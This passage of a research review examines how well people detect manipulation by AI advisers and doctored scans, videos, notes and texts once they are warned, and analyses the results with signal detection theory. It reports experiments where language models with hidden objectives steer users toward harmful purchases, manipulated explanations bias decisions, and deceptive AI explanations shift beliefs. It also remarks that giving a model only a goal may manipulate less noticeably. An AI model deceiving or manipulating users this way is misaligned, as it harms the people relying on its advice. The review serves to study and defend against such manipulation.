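The shifts are shares of decisions, three per person, and include moves from one harmful option to another. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser in the shopping scenarios, but the 28.3% comes from the detailed results, where the possible outcomes add up to 100%. The effect is large with either number. The share of decisions that moved to the good option was 31.7% with the neutral adviser and about 5% with the manipulative ones.

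Sabour and colleagues take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. That's plausible for many of them, but people can suspect an adviser's motives and still find it helpful. Of the 38 people whose shopping adviser used tactics, 30 called it helpful and 11 remarked on signs of influence, so at least three did both.

The remarks came from an open question about participants' overall impressions. The researchers read the answers and marked those that mentioned influence, for example by suggesting that the adviser had an ulterior motive. In the shopping scenarios, 16 of the 76 people with a manipulative adviser made such a remark, compared with none of the 40 with a neutral adviser. In the emotional scenarios, 7 of the 78 people with a manipulative adviser did, compared with 1 of the 39 with a neutral adviser, a difference that could easily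 be due to chance.

People voiced more suspicion about influence in the shopping scenarios than in the emotional ones, but they also made more harmful shifts there. The adviser's tactics may help to explain the suspicion. When it advised on purchases, it more often diverted attention from drawbacks (23.1% of replies, against 14.4% in the emotional scenarios), justified them (15.8% against 8.8%) and created urgency (3.0% against 0.3%). Most adults have met these methods in shops. In the emotional scenarios, the adviser tried to create positive feelings about an option in 45.8% of its replies, which is hard to tell apart from ordinary support.

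Adding tactics to the hidden objective did not increase harmful shifts, but in the shopping scenarios 11 people remarked on influence, compared with 5 when the model had only the objective. The groups were so small that chance could also explain this difference. If it held up in a larger sample, it would mean the textbook tactics made manipulation easier to notice but no more effective, so a manipulator would do better to give the model only a goal.

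The scenarios were hypothetical. Participants played a user whose needs the researchers had written out, and they risked no money. People might be more careful when spending their own money, or more easily swayed about their own problems. At the end, the researchers explained the study's purpose and the best options to everyone, but they collected no answers after this disclosure.

### Manipulated explanations

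In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin tested the effect of changing an AI's explanations while leaving its recommendations the same. In one task, participants saw a person's age, education, occupation and other details, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI gave its own prediction and showed how strongly each detail counted for or against it. The genuine explanations came from LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for estimating these contributions.

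Li and Yin produced the manipulated explanations by first recording how 272 people responded to recommendations and explanations in four tasks. They trained a model to predict these responses, then searched for explanations that would push the predicted response in a chosen direction. In the income task, they aimed for "above $50,000" when the person whose income was being predicted was a man and "below" when that person was a woman. They also constrained the search so that the explanation as a whole would still support the AI's recommendation.

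Li and Yin then compared 310 people who saw manipulated explanations with 603 who saw genuine ones. Each person judged 15 cases. They measured unfairness as the gap in error rates between two groups, such as men and women. Manipulated explanations widened the gap in false positives when people judged income and the risk of reoffending, and the gap in false negatives when they judged whether a text was politically biased. In a task about toxic language, the effect was only marginally significant.

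Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal, but they did not ask participants about manipulation. Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on usefulness, transparency, comprehensibility, satisfaction and agreement with their own reasoning, and also rated their trust in the AI. Average ratings hardly differed between manipulated and genuine explanations. The clearest exception was in the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI less when they saw manipulated explanations than when they saw LIME's.

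Similar ratings are weak evidence that nobody noticed anything. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, so they had no way of knowing what a normal one looked like. Some of the genuine explanations looked odd too. An explanation should roughly add up to the AI's prediction, and in the income task the correlation between the two was 0.88 for SHAP, 0.57 for the manipulated explanations and 0.41 for LIME. A participant who found the manipulated explanations confusing might have found the LIME ones even more confusing.

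The bias was also spread over many cases. No single explanation had to contain an obvious falsehood, so to notice the bias a participant would have had to compare how the explanations treated men and women across the 15 profiles. A reviewer who checks cases one at a time has the same difficulty, however careful each check is.

Li and Yin also used their method to help people, by steering them toward the decision most likely to be correct. This improved accuracy in three of the four tasks, and again the ratings barely changed. The ratings therefore did not distinguish misleading explanations from helpful ones, or identify who had noticed something.

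### Comparing remarks with guesses

| Study | What people answered | When | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether there was manipulation | After disclosure | 60% hits, 30% false positives |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | An open question about their impressions | Before disclosure | 13% and 29% remarked on influence, 0% with the neutral adviser |
| Li and Yin | Six ratings | Without being asked about manipulation | Few differences from genuine explanations |

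The detection rate in the table is higher with disclosure (60%, compared with 13% to 29% without it), but so is the false-positive rate (30%, compared with 0%). With the usual correction for a rate of zero, d′ in the shopping scenarios is about 1.2 for the adviser with a hidden objective and 1.7 for the one that also used tactics. Both are higher than the 0.78 from the study with disclosure, although far fewer people spoke up in the shopping scenarios.

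These values are too unstable to show that people detect manipulation better when nobody asks. If just one of the 40 people with the neutral adviser had remarked on influence, the values would fall to about 0.7 and 1.3. The comparison does show how misleading the raw percentages are. People who volunteer a remark have a strict criterion, because they must notice something, interpret it as influence and think it worth mentioning.

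A direct question after a notice removes most of these steps, so it detects weaker suspicions, but it also counts guesses. To correct roughly for guessing, suppose that people in the manipulated condition either truly recognised the manipulation or guessed, and that the guessers said "manipulated" 30% of the time, as users of the neutral system did. About 43% of the group would then have truly recognised the manipulation, and lucky guesses would make up the other 17 percentage points of the 60% who said "manipulated". Signal detection theory doesn't divide people so neatly into those who know and those who guess, but 43% is a more sensible number than 60% to compare with the unprompted remarks.

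The rest of the gap could come from differences between the advisers. Choi and colleagues manipulated documents and their presentation, while Sabour and colleagues manipulated a conversation. None of these studies gave two groups the same adviser, then asked one group for impressions and the other for a guess after a notice, so the effect of the question can't be separated from the effect of the adviser.

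*DiscourseFlip* (2026) tested two groups on a RAG system that the researchers had slanted on two topics, Joe Biden and LeBron James. One group asked the system questions and then reported their own opinions, which moved in the intended direction. The other group was asked to judge whether its answers were normal or deliberately manipulated. Separating the groups kept the question about manipulation from affecting the opinions. However, people who used the clean system reported only their opinions, so there is no false-positive rate for the judgements. The second group is also a poor guide to how much the first one noticed, because people whose only job is to look for manipulation will read more suspiciously than people who want an answer.

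## Do people find doctored images and documents once they are warned?

Warnings helped people detect doctored items in some experiments, but warned people almost never found what somebody had removed, and they also rejected many genuine items. This happened even though a doctored scan, video or sick note ought to be easier to detect than the influence of an AI adviser, which can be spread across a whole conversation. A warned person has only a single item to check and can inspect it closely.

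### Tumours added and tumours removed

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tampered with CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) of people's lungs. They added tumours to some healthy lungs and removed every tumour from some diseased ones. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. Thirty of these scans had tumours added, 30 had tumours removed, and 20 were untouched. The researchers then told the radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans, five with tumours added, five with tumours removed and ten untouched. This time they asked the radiologists to identify which tumours were fake, which were real, and where a tumour had been removed.

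The table shows how often the tampering led to a wrong diagnosis.

| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added tumours, overall | 99.2% | 70% |
| Removed tumours, overall | 95.8% | 90% |
| Added tumours, radiologists only | 99% | 60% |
| Removed tumours, radiologists only | 94% | 87% |

The paper gives both sets of figures in different places. Counting a cancer-screening program as a fourth reader in the overall figures would exactly explain the difference, since the tampering fooled that program every time. The lower figures are therefore the better guide to what people can do.

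These results rest on few cases, though. After disclosure, three radiologists each read five scans of each kind, making 15 readings per kind. The added tumours failed to fool them in 6 readings and the removals in 2. The improvement on added tumours is far too large to be chance, because before disclosure these had failed to fool them in only 1 reading in 90. The gap between 6 and 2 could be chance. The individual spots that the radiologists marked are better evidence. They recognised 2 of 30 removals and reported a removal at 5 of 23 spots where nothing had been removed, which gives no sign that they could find removals. They were 61% accurate when judging whether visible tumours were fake.

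One likely reason is that an added tumour gives the radiologist something specific to question. Radiologists look at every tumour anyway, so once warned, they can check whether each one looks real. A removed tumour leaves what seems to be healthy tissue, so they have to suspect the whole scan, and these scans averaged about 230 image slices each. Even a radiologist who finds an odd patch can't see what used to be there. Correcting the diagnosis would mean reporting a cancer that the scan doesn't show, which is a bigger step than doubting a visible tumour. The purchasing manager has the same problem with Birch's missing recall.

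The experiment can't show that this is the whole explanation, because healthy tissue may be easier to fake than a tumour. The quality of the fake mattered too. When Mirsky and colleagues tried a cruder method that didn't match the tumour to its surroundings, one of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten real tumours fake.

### One deepfake among five videos

A deepfake is a video, image or recording created or altered with AI to look or sound real. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) told 365 people in the UK that at least one of the five short videos they were about to see of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake. After showing the videos, the researchers asked which were deepfakes. Only one was, and 21.6% of participants picked that video and no others.

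That is close to the 20% expected from guessing, but participants could pick as many videos as they liked. The 45% who picked more than one were all counted as wrong, even if the deepfake was among their picks. The 20% baseline only makes sense for those who picked a single video, and 39.3% of them were right. They could identify the deepfake to some extent, although people who settled on one video may also have been the better judges.

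Sorting all five videos correctly is also a demanding test. Someone who judges each one independently with 74% accuracy will succeed only about 22% of the time, so the 21.6% is compatible with a moderate ability to recognise a single deepfake.

Two further groups got no warning. One watched five real videos, and the other watched the same series with one video replaced by the deepfake. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes, so there was no sign that people detected the deepfake without a warning. The warning probably helped, but the size of its effect is unknown because the warned group was also asked a different question.

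In the unwarned groups, people who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they weren't significantly better at distinguishing a series with a deepfake from one without. Younger people were also more likely to report something odd, yet in the warned group older people identified the deepfake more often. People's confidence didn't predict whether they succeeded.

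### Radiologists and synthetic X-rays

Two studies from 2026 tested whether radiologists can tell real X-rays from synthetic ones. In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, 2026), warned radiologists gave the right answer 75% of the time. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), radiologists caught 45% of the fakes. The two groups were about equally good at telling real from fake, even though these percentages, which measure different things, are far apart.

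Tordjman and colleagues first had 17 radiologists from six countries diagnose 154 X-rays and rate their quality, without mentioning that half were synthetic. When asked if they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (the 41% in many headlines) said that some images were AI-generated, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The wording in the Radiological Society of North America's announcement, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, is that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which could be misread as 41% of the images. The researchers did not measure how many images the seven had noticed.

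The researchers then revealed the purpose of the study, and the radiologists judged each image. Their mean accuracy was 75%, with individuals ranging from 58% to 92%. Because 75% is the share of verdicts that were correct, comparing it with the earlier 41%, which is a share of radiologists, doesn't show how much disclosure improved detection. On another 110 chest X-rays, with fakes from a different generator, mean accuracy was 70%.

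Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, quotes Tordjman as saying that one in five fakes escaped detection, which would mean a hit rate of about 80%. With equal numbers of real and fake images, 75% accuracy then implies a false-positive rate of about 30% and a d′ of about 1.4.

Radiologists' years of experience, which ranged from 0 to 40, made no difference to how well they spotted fakes, and neither did familiarity with AI, according to a summary in the urgent-care journal JUCM. Specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists, perhaps because the most common giveaway was overly smooth bone. The radiologists diagnosed real and synthetic X-rays equally well, at about 92% accuracy, so diagnosing an X-ray correctly didn't reveal that it was fake.

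Tordjman and colleagues gave the same task to four AI models:

| Model | Accuracy on the first set |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% |

GPT-4o had generated these fakes, which may have helped it and its successor, GPT-5, detect them. Hall reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.5% on images from the other generator. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

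### How much did a real X-ray for comparison help?

Wang and colleagues had four radiologists judge 1,600 chest X-rays one at a time. The hit rate was 45.0% and the false-positive rate 7.6%, which gives:

d′ = z(0.450) − z(0.076) = −0.126 − (−1.434) ≈ 1.31

c = −½ (−0.126 − 1.434) ≈ 0.78

The d′ is close to the 1.4 in the other study, but the criterion is much stricter, meaning these radiologists said "synthetic" only when they were fairly sure. With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, they would have caught about 74% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 26% of the real images. Most of the difference between the two headline numbers therefore comes from how readily the radiologists called an image synthetic.

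Being strict about calling images synthetic lowered the radiologists' accuracy in this study, because 80% of the images were synthetic. The radiologists didn't know this proportion. Someone who called every image synthetic would have been right 80% of the time, whereas the radiologists were right in 54.5% of their judgements. The high share of synthetic images also helped make 96% of their "synthetic" verdicts correct. That percentage would be much lower in a hospital, where nearly all images are real.

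In the second part of the study, the researchers went back to fakes that each radiologist had missed, using only those an AI model had made by editing a real, healthy X-ray. They showed each fake beside a real X-ray with the same disease and asked which was synthetic. The radiologists now picked the right one 79.1% of the time for fakes from OpenAI's image generator and 84.4% for fakes from Google's.

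The real X-ray served as a comparator, an authentic version against which a person can check a suspect item. The comparator doesn't explain the whole result, because guessing alone would get 50% right in this task, and because the radiologists' strict criterion no longer held them back when they had to choose between two images.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much this would achieve by itself, if we assume that the radiologists formed the same impressions as before and picked the odder image in each pair.

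| | OpenAI's generator | Google's generator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hit rate on single images | 30.2% | 37.8% |
| Correct on missed fakes, by guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Correct on missed fakes, predicted from the first impressions | 64% | 67% |
| Correct on missed fakes, observed | 79.1% | 84.4% |

By this calculation, about half of the improvement over guessing comes from dropping the criterion and the other half from new information. The comparator probably supplied that information, although some of it could have come from looking again. A real X-ray could also appear in two pairs, once with a fake from each generator, so a radiologist who recognised it the second time could work out the answer. The calculation also treats the four radiologists as one average person, although their individual results in this task ranged from 61% to 98%.

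The comparison image was a real X-ray of another patient with the same condition, not the original of the fake. An original, such as the manager's delivery log, should help more.

Fakes based on a real X-ray were harder to detect than those the models generated from a written description alone (34.0% against 56.1%). This suggests that doctored documents will also be hard to detect, because a person who tampers with one can usually change a single detail and leave everything else authentic.

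### Altered doctors' notes

Yadav and Yadav (2026), in *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, tested alterations of that kind. They asked participants to imagine they were teaching assistants checking doctors' notes from students who had missed an exam. Participants knew that someone might have altered some of the notes with AI. Each saw three unaltered notes and three in which an AI model had changed one detail, such as the patient's name, the doctor or the date. The researchers used only altered notes in which the requested change had worked and nothing else had changed. Participants either accepted each note or flagged it as suspicious.

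The 116 people in the final sample flagged 125 of 348 altered notes, a hit rate of 35.9%. Precision was 45.1%, so they also flagged about 152 of the 348 unaltered notes, or 44%. They were slightly more likely to flag an unaltered note than an altered one (d′ of about −0.2).

The unaltered notes may explain why. They were templates from an online image search, and some had placeholder names such as "John Doe". If the AI model replaced "John Doe" with a realistic name, the altered note would look more authentic than the original. A participant who flagged the original because of its name would have shown good judgement, but the study would count this as a mistake. Yadav and Yadav don't mention this among the study's limitations.

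Placeholders probably don't fully explain the result. Each template had three or four editable details, and each altered note differed in only one, so an altered note could easily still say "John Doe". That weakens the placeholders' effect, which would be consistent with a small reversal like this one. Untidy images don't seem to explain the low hit rate, which was still 35.6% when the researchers asked participants to ignore cropping and judge only the content. Repeating the study with realistic names in all the notes would show whether d′ rises to zero or above.

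No small group of participants seemed especially perceptive either. Six of the 116 judged five of their six notes correctly, fewer than the roughly 11 expected if everyone had flipped a coin for each note.

I doubt improved templates would produce much better results, because a well-edited date doesn't show that it was changed. A real teaching assistant could call the clinic, but the participants had only the note.

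### Does practice help?

Some people are very good at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people judge articles, half written by human journalists and half by language models. Four people who didn't use language models for writing correctly flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones (d′ of about 0.1). Five people who often used them for writing and editing correctly flagged 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4% (d′ of about 3.2). The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They had no training for the task and got no feedback on their answers.

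The researchers noticed that one frequent chatbot user scored almost perfectly, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Practice is a plausible explanation for their scores, but people who edit text for a living may have been unusually attentive readers before they used a chatbot.

The skill can also fail suddenly. One of the five caught 87% to 100% of the AI-written articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% when the articles came from a newer model, OpenAI's o1-pro. This person took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and the newer model used both. In the last round, when the researchers told the model to avoid typical signs of AI writing, this person caught none. The other four still did well, but models have changed a great deal since that study.

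Most readers do much worse than this. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 43.0% of the AI-altered posts and wrongly called about 22% of the human-written ones AI-altered, for a d′ of about 0.6. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news articles and could not reliably distinguish machine-written articles from human ones.

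Experiments that give people the practice are a better test of whether it works, and they show much smaller gains. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge videos, then judge the same videos again with corrective feedback. On one of the two video collections, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0%. Some of that gain may come from remembering particular videos.

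In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of AI-generated images. The analysts judged one set of images before the lesson and another after it, and half saw the sets in the opposite order. They report that accuracy rose 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, mainly because of gains on real images. I think this figure is too high, because the regression term behind it mostly reflects how much harder one set was than the other. When I use the paper's coefficients to compare the same images before and after the lesson, the gain is 5 or 6 points, with about 8 on fakes and 3 on real images. The reported increase in d′, 0.36, fits the smaller figure.

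Training can also make people more suspicious of real images. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short session raised overall accuracy by 3.7 points but made people worse at recognising real faces as real. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) compares general training with training on fakes from one AI model. Detection of fakes improved in nine of ten conditions, but after general training people wrongly rejected more real images for some of the models. Training on a specific model didn't have this side effect. It may therefore be best to train people on fakes from the model a forger uses, which is difficult if the forger is unknown or keeps changing tools.

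General knowledge helps less. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), explaining how AI generates images didn't help people recognise them. Professional expertise has a mixed record. In Kamali and colleagues' study, analysts with some experience in digital forensics started at about 74% accuracy and those with none at 63%, but each group had only about ten people. *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* reports that radiologists averaged only 59% on fake knee X-rays and orthopaedic surgeons 65%. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that people with an exceptional memory for faces were better than others at detecting synthetic ones.

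### Recognising AI text is different from finding a manipulation

In Russell and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users judged whether a person or a language model had written an article. They relied mostly on style, such as words that language models use often and predictable sentence patterns. These clues run through a whole text, so a reader who misses one will come across another. Changing a figure from 88% to 98% leaves no stylistic clues, and a reader gets only one chance to notice the change.

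Recognising AI writing doesn't help much in the supplier case, because the manager already knows that a language model wrote the summary. An accurate summary and a slanted one may have the same vocabulary and tidy sentences, which don't make either one suspicious. Russell and colleagues didn't examine factual accuracy, which seemed to matter little as a clue for their readers.

The skill would be more useful one step earlier, when a reader checks the source documents. If somebody used a chatbot to forge the independent audit of Birch and put it in the company's files, an experienced reader might notice that it sounds machine-written. That would not prove the audit was fake, because a real auditor may also use a chatbot to write up real findings, and a forger can write a fake audit without one. Loth and colleagues sensibly ask readers separately whether a person or a machine wrote an article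 and whether its news was legitimate or fake.

### What separates the better results from the worse ones?

The table puts the results on a common scale where the published figures allow it.

| Readers and task | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent chatbot users, AI-written articles | 92.7% | 4% | 3.2 |
| 17 radiologists, synthetic X-rays | about 80% | about 30% | 1.4 |
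| Four radiologists, synthetic X-rays | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.3 |
| People who didn't write with chatbots, AI-written articles | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.1 |
| Online participants, notes with one changed detail | 35.9% | 44% | −0.2 |
| Three radiologists, removed tumours | 7% | 22% | −0.7 |

The last value comes from so few cases that the true value could be zero. The other rows differ in readers, materials and questions, so the ranking is only suggestive.

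Still, readers did best when AI had produced the entire item and left traces throughout. They did worst when someone had changed or removed one thing and left a plausible result. An older study supports the idea that detection depends more on the traces than on the reader. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists couldn't tell synthetic chest X-rays from real ones at a low resolution. At a higher resolution, where the generator left visible flaws, their accuracy was 71%. The comparison between the two groups of article readers shows that the reader matters too, at least when there are traces to learn.

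A supplier summary with one false number belongs near the bottom of the table, even if the manager has a lot of experience with language models. Having something to compare the summary with could help, as it improved the radiologists' results without any training. Wang and colleagues point out that doctors rarely have a matching real X-ray to hand, and they recommend provenance records instead of visual inspection. The purchasing manager, however, does have a delivery log to check the summary against.

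## Why does a warning not reveal the manipulation?

A warning tells people that something may be wrong, but it doesn't add any information to the page they have to judge. The IT department's message doesn't mention Birch's recall or give its true delivery rate. This explains much, but not all, of the results so far. People also miss changes in plain view, distrust the wrong items, and believe that the manipulated material hardly affected them. Each of these failures needs its own explanation, and a better warning could help with some more than others.

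### The text may hold no trace

A manager who has only the summary can't detect an omitted product recall or a flattering comparison by reading more carefully, because every sentence is still true. In signal detection theory, this means that clean and manipulated summaries produce the same distribution of suspicion in the reader. The reader's ability to tell them apart, called d′, is therefore zero wherever they set the threshold for calling a summary manipulated.

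If this is the problem, a little outside knowledge will help where extra time and suspicion won't. The radiologists' results fit this. Radiologists who had been warned showed no sign of being able to find removed tumours, while others did much better once they had a real X-ray beside the fake.

In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2021) makes a similar argument about spoken lies. He points out that people outside the laboratory rarely catch lies by watching the speaker. They check facts, consider motives and draw on what they already know, and they do much better this way than the usual experiments suggest. When a statement has no context to check it against, he expects accuracy to stay near chance even if people think carefully.

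Readers may not feel that anything is missing, either. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four Amazon products after seeing the product description, an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves. The researchers made the summary and the set of reviews each lean positive or negative. When both leaned the same way, participants saw only one side, yet in 89.3% of cases their comments indicated that they had all the information they needed. When the two leaned opposite ways, participants saw both sides, but the figure fell to 80.6%. These percentages are rough because they come from the researchers' reading of answers to an optional question. Still, people seem to have felt well informed more often when their sources agreed, even though sources that disagreed gave them more information. Similarly, a summary that leaves out all the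 bad news about Birch contains nothing that contradicts the good news, so readers may feel they have the full picture.

Some participants did notice the gap and asked for negative reviews after seeing positive ones, or vice versa. A reader who expects every supplier to have some drawback can likewise become suspicious of a summary that mentions none.

The missing trace can't explain every failure, because some manipulated material does contain detectable signs. Choi and colleagues' participants recognised the manipulated adviser more often than they wrongly suspected the neutral one, so they must have had some evidence of the manipulation. The missing trace also can't explain why people miss a change between two versions they have just seen.

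### Warned people become more suspicious without seeing more

Psychologists have studied a similar task, lie detection, for decades. They record some people lying and others telling the truth, then ask other people to judge each statement. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements, and their mean d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, was 0.24. The judges all knew that some statements might be lies, so their position was similar to that of people who have received a general warning.

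The studies Bond and DePaulo analyzed differed more in how readily judges believed speakers than in how well they told lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and on truths was −0.53). The share of statements they believed had almost no correlation with the share they judged correctly (−0.008). Bond and DePaulo conclude that most of the variation between studies in accuracy on lies and on truths comes from the judges' thresholds for believing a speaker.

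The table shows how changing the threshold would affect readers of 100 manipulated and 100 clean supplier summaries if their d′ were also 0.24.

| Reader | Criterion (c) | Manipulated summaries flagged | Clean summaries flagged | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusting | 0.8 | 25 | 18 | 107 |
| Neutral | 0 | 55 | 45 | 110 |
| Suspicious | −0.8 | 82 | 75 | 107 |

If a warning made trusting readers suspicious, they would catch more than three times as many manipulated summaries, but they would also reject three quarters of the good ones. They would be no better at telling the two apart. A company that counted only the manipulated summaries its staff caught would think the warning had worked.

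According to Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them until something triggers doubt, and doubting takes effort. This default usually works well because most communication is honest. It also means that the 54% overstates how accurately people detect lies when nobody has raised the subject of lying. In Levine's example, research assistants pose as fellow participants in psychology experiments, and the real participants almost never suspect them, so accuracy is near zero.

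A warning has some effect because it makes people consider the possibility of deception. In 1990, Levine and Steven McCornack found that warning people about deception reduced their tendency to believe but did not remove it. In later work, suspicion made people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Stel and colleagues reported a worse result in 2020. Participants who had been made distrustful judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars. Levine doubts that this result generalizes. The signs people look for, such as blinking or avoiding eye contact, reveal almost nothing about lying, so relying on them should produce accuracy at chance, not far below it. He suspects that the speakers in this study were unusual, which can easily happen because most of these experiments use few speakers.

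A supplier summary has no face or voice, but the results probably carry over to some extent. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged written transcripts about as accurately as recordings with sound, and silent video least accurately.

Discrimination can improve when people get better evidence, and a change of threshold doesn't explain that improvement. In *Deception detection and question effects*, Levine (2023) had 81 South Korean students judge interviews with Americans. The students' accuracy ranged from about 30% to 65%, depending on the type of question the interviewee was asked. Some questions presumably drew out answers that gave the judges better evidence. A general warning about a summary provides no such evidence, but a specific one might if it led the manager to check the delivery log.

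### People judge by how the text sounds

Warned readers may base their suspicion on the wrong cues. According to Levine, people in conversation go by a speaker's overall manner, which misleads them about smooth liars and awkward honest people. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo also found that people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who did not.

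*Why do lie-catchers fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that seeming incompetent correlated strongly with being judged a liar (0.59). Signs of incompetence are a poor guide to whether a language model's summary is false, because the summary will usually be fluent, confident and neatly organised, with citations in the right places, whether or not its content is true. A reader who looks for sloppiness will accept a polished forgery and question an honest report with typing errors. The placeholder names in the genuine doctors' notes may have misled people in this way.

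An explanation can also make a false claim more convincing. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in 589 participants, who rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by the early language model GPT-3. Both the verdicts and the reasons were sometimes deceptive.

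A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

Danry and colleagues then compared logically valid explanations with invalid ones. An explanation is valid if its claims would establish the verdict if they were true. In the supplier case, "Birch is the most punctual because it delivers 98% of orders on time and nobody else exceeds 96%" is valid, even though the 98% figure is false. "Birch is the most punctual because it has made cables since 1962" is invalid because, even if Birch has made cables since then, that doesn't establish that it is the most punctual.

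Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines, but there was no significant difference for true headlines. People therefore respond to some flaws at least some of the time. Nobody asked the participants whether they had noticed the gap in the reasoning, so they may just have found the invalid explanations less convincing without noticing the gap.

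An invalid argument is also easier to detect than most manipulation, because the flaw is in the text itself. Changing 88% to 98% makes a premise false but leaves the logic intact.

In this experiment, people who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines more when a deceptive explanation came with them, perhaps out of overconfidence. The researchers selected the explanations for quality and did not warn participants in advance that the AI might deceive them. A warning might have weakened these effects.

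Relying on bad cues may not be the main reason people miss spoken lies, so teaching them better cues may not help much. As Levine notes, Hartwig and Bond found that people already tend to rely more on the cues that have more diagnostic value, but even those cues are weak. Much of the problem, then, is the lack of a trace.

### People take over choices that they did not make

When Taya and colleagues swapped the faces that people had chosen, the swap left substantial evidence, yet most people didn't object while explaining their choice. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

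Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported the original experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of faces, photographed on cards, and asked them to choose one face from each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when their later reports are included. Using faces that looked less alike made no difference. Even participants who saw dissimilar faces and could take as long as they liked to choose noticed no more than 27% of swaps at the time.

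Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, as someone who had picked a blonde woman might praise her dark hair. Their explanations were as detailed, emotional and certain as those for real choices. In interviews afterwards, most of the people who had missed every swap still believed they would notice one. Someone who believes this has little reason to think a warning about tampering applies to them.

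Johansson and colleagues drew no conclusions about the mechanism. One plausible account is that people often work out why they chose something by looking at what they seem to have chosen. They can easily find good reasons for either face, and once they have stated those reasons, the choice feels like their own.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found the same effect in a task that AI companies depend on to train language models. People choose the better of two answers, and the company adjusts the model towards the preferred kind. Wu gave 50 people 20 pairs of answers each. After each choice, the next page usually showed the selected answer alone and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, it showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labelled it as the participant's choice.

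Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant, asked why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some of the 91% of swaps counted as undetected may still have been noticed. Two AI raters counted a detection only if the participant explicitly wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had selected. 40% of participants showed some form of awareness, and nine described the manipulation in the questionnaire afterwards despite never objecting during the task. Some justifications also fitted the original answer better than the one on the screen. Grassi and colleagues' pupil measurements likewise suggest that people notice more than they report.

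Wu argues that this hardly matters to the company collecting the feedback, because it records the wrong preference either way. Similarly, if the manager approving the contract has a doubt about Birch but doesn't mention it, the contract goes ahead.

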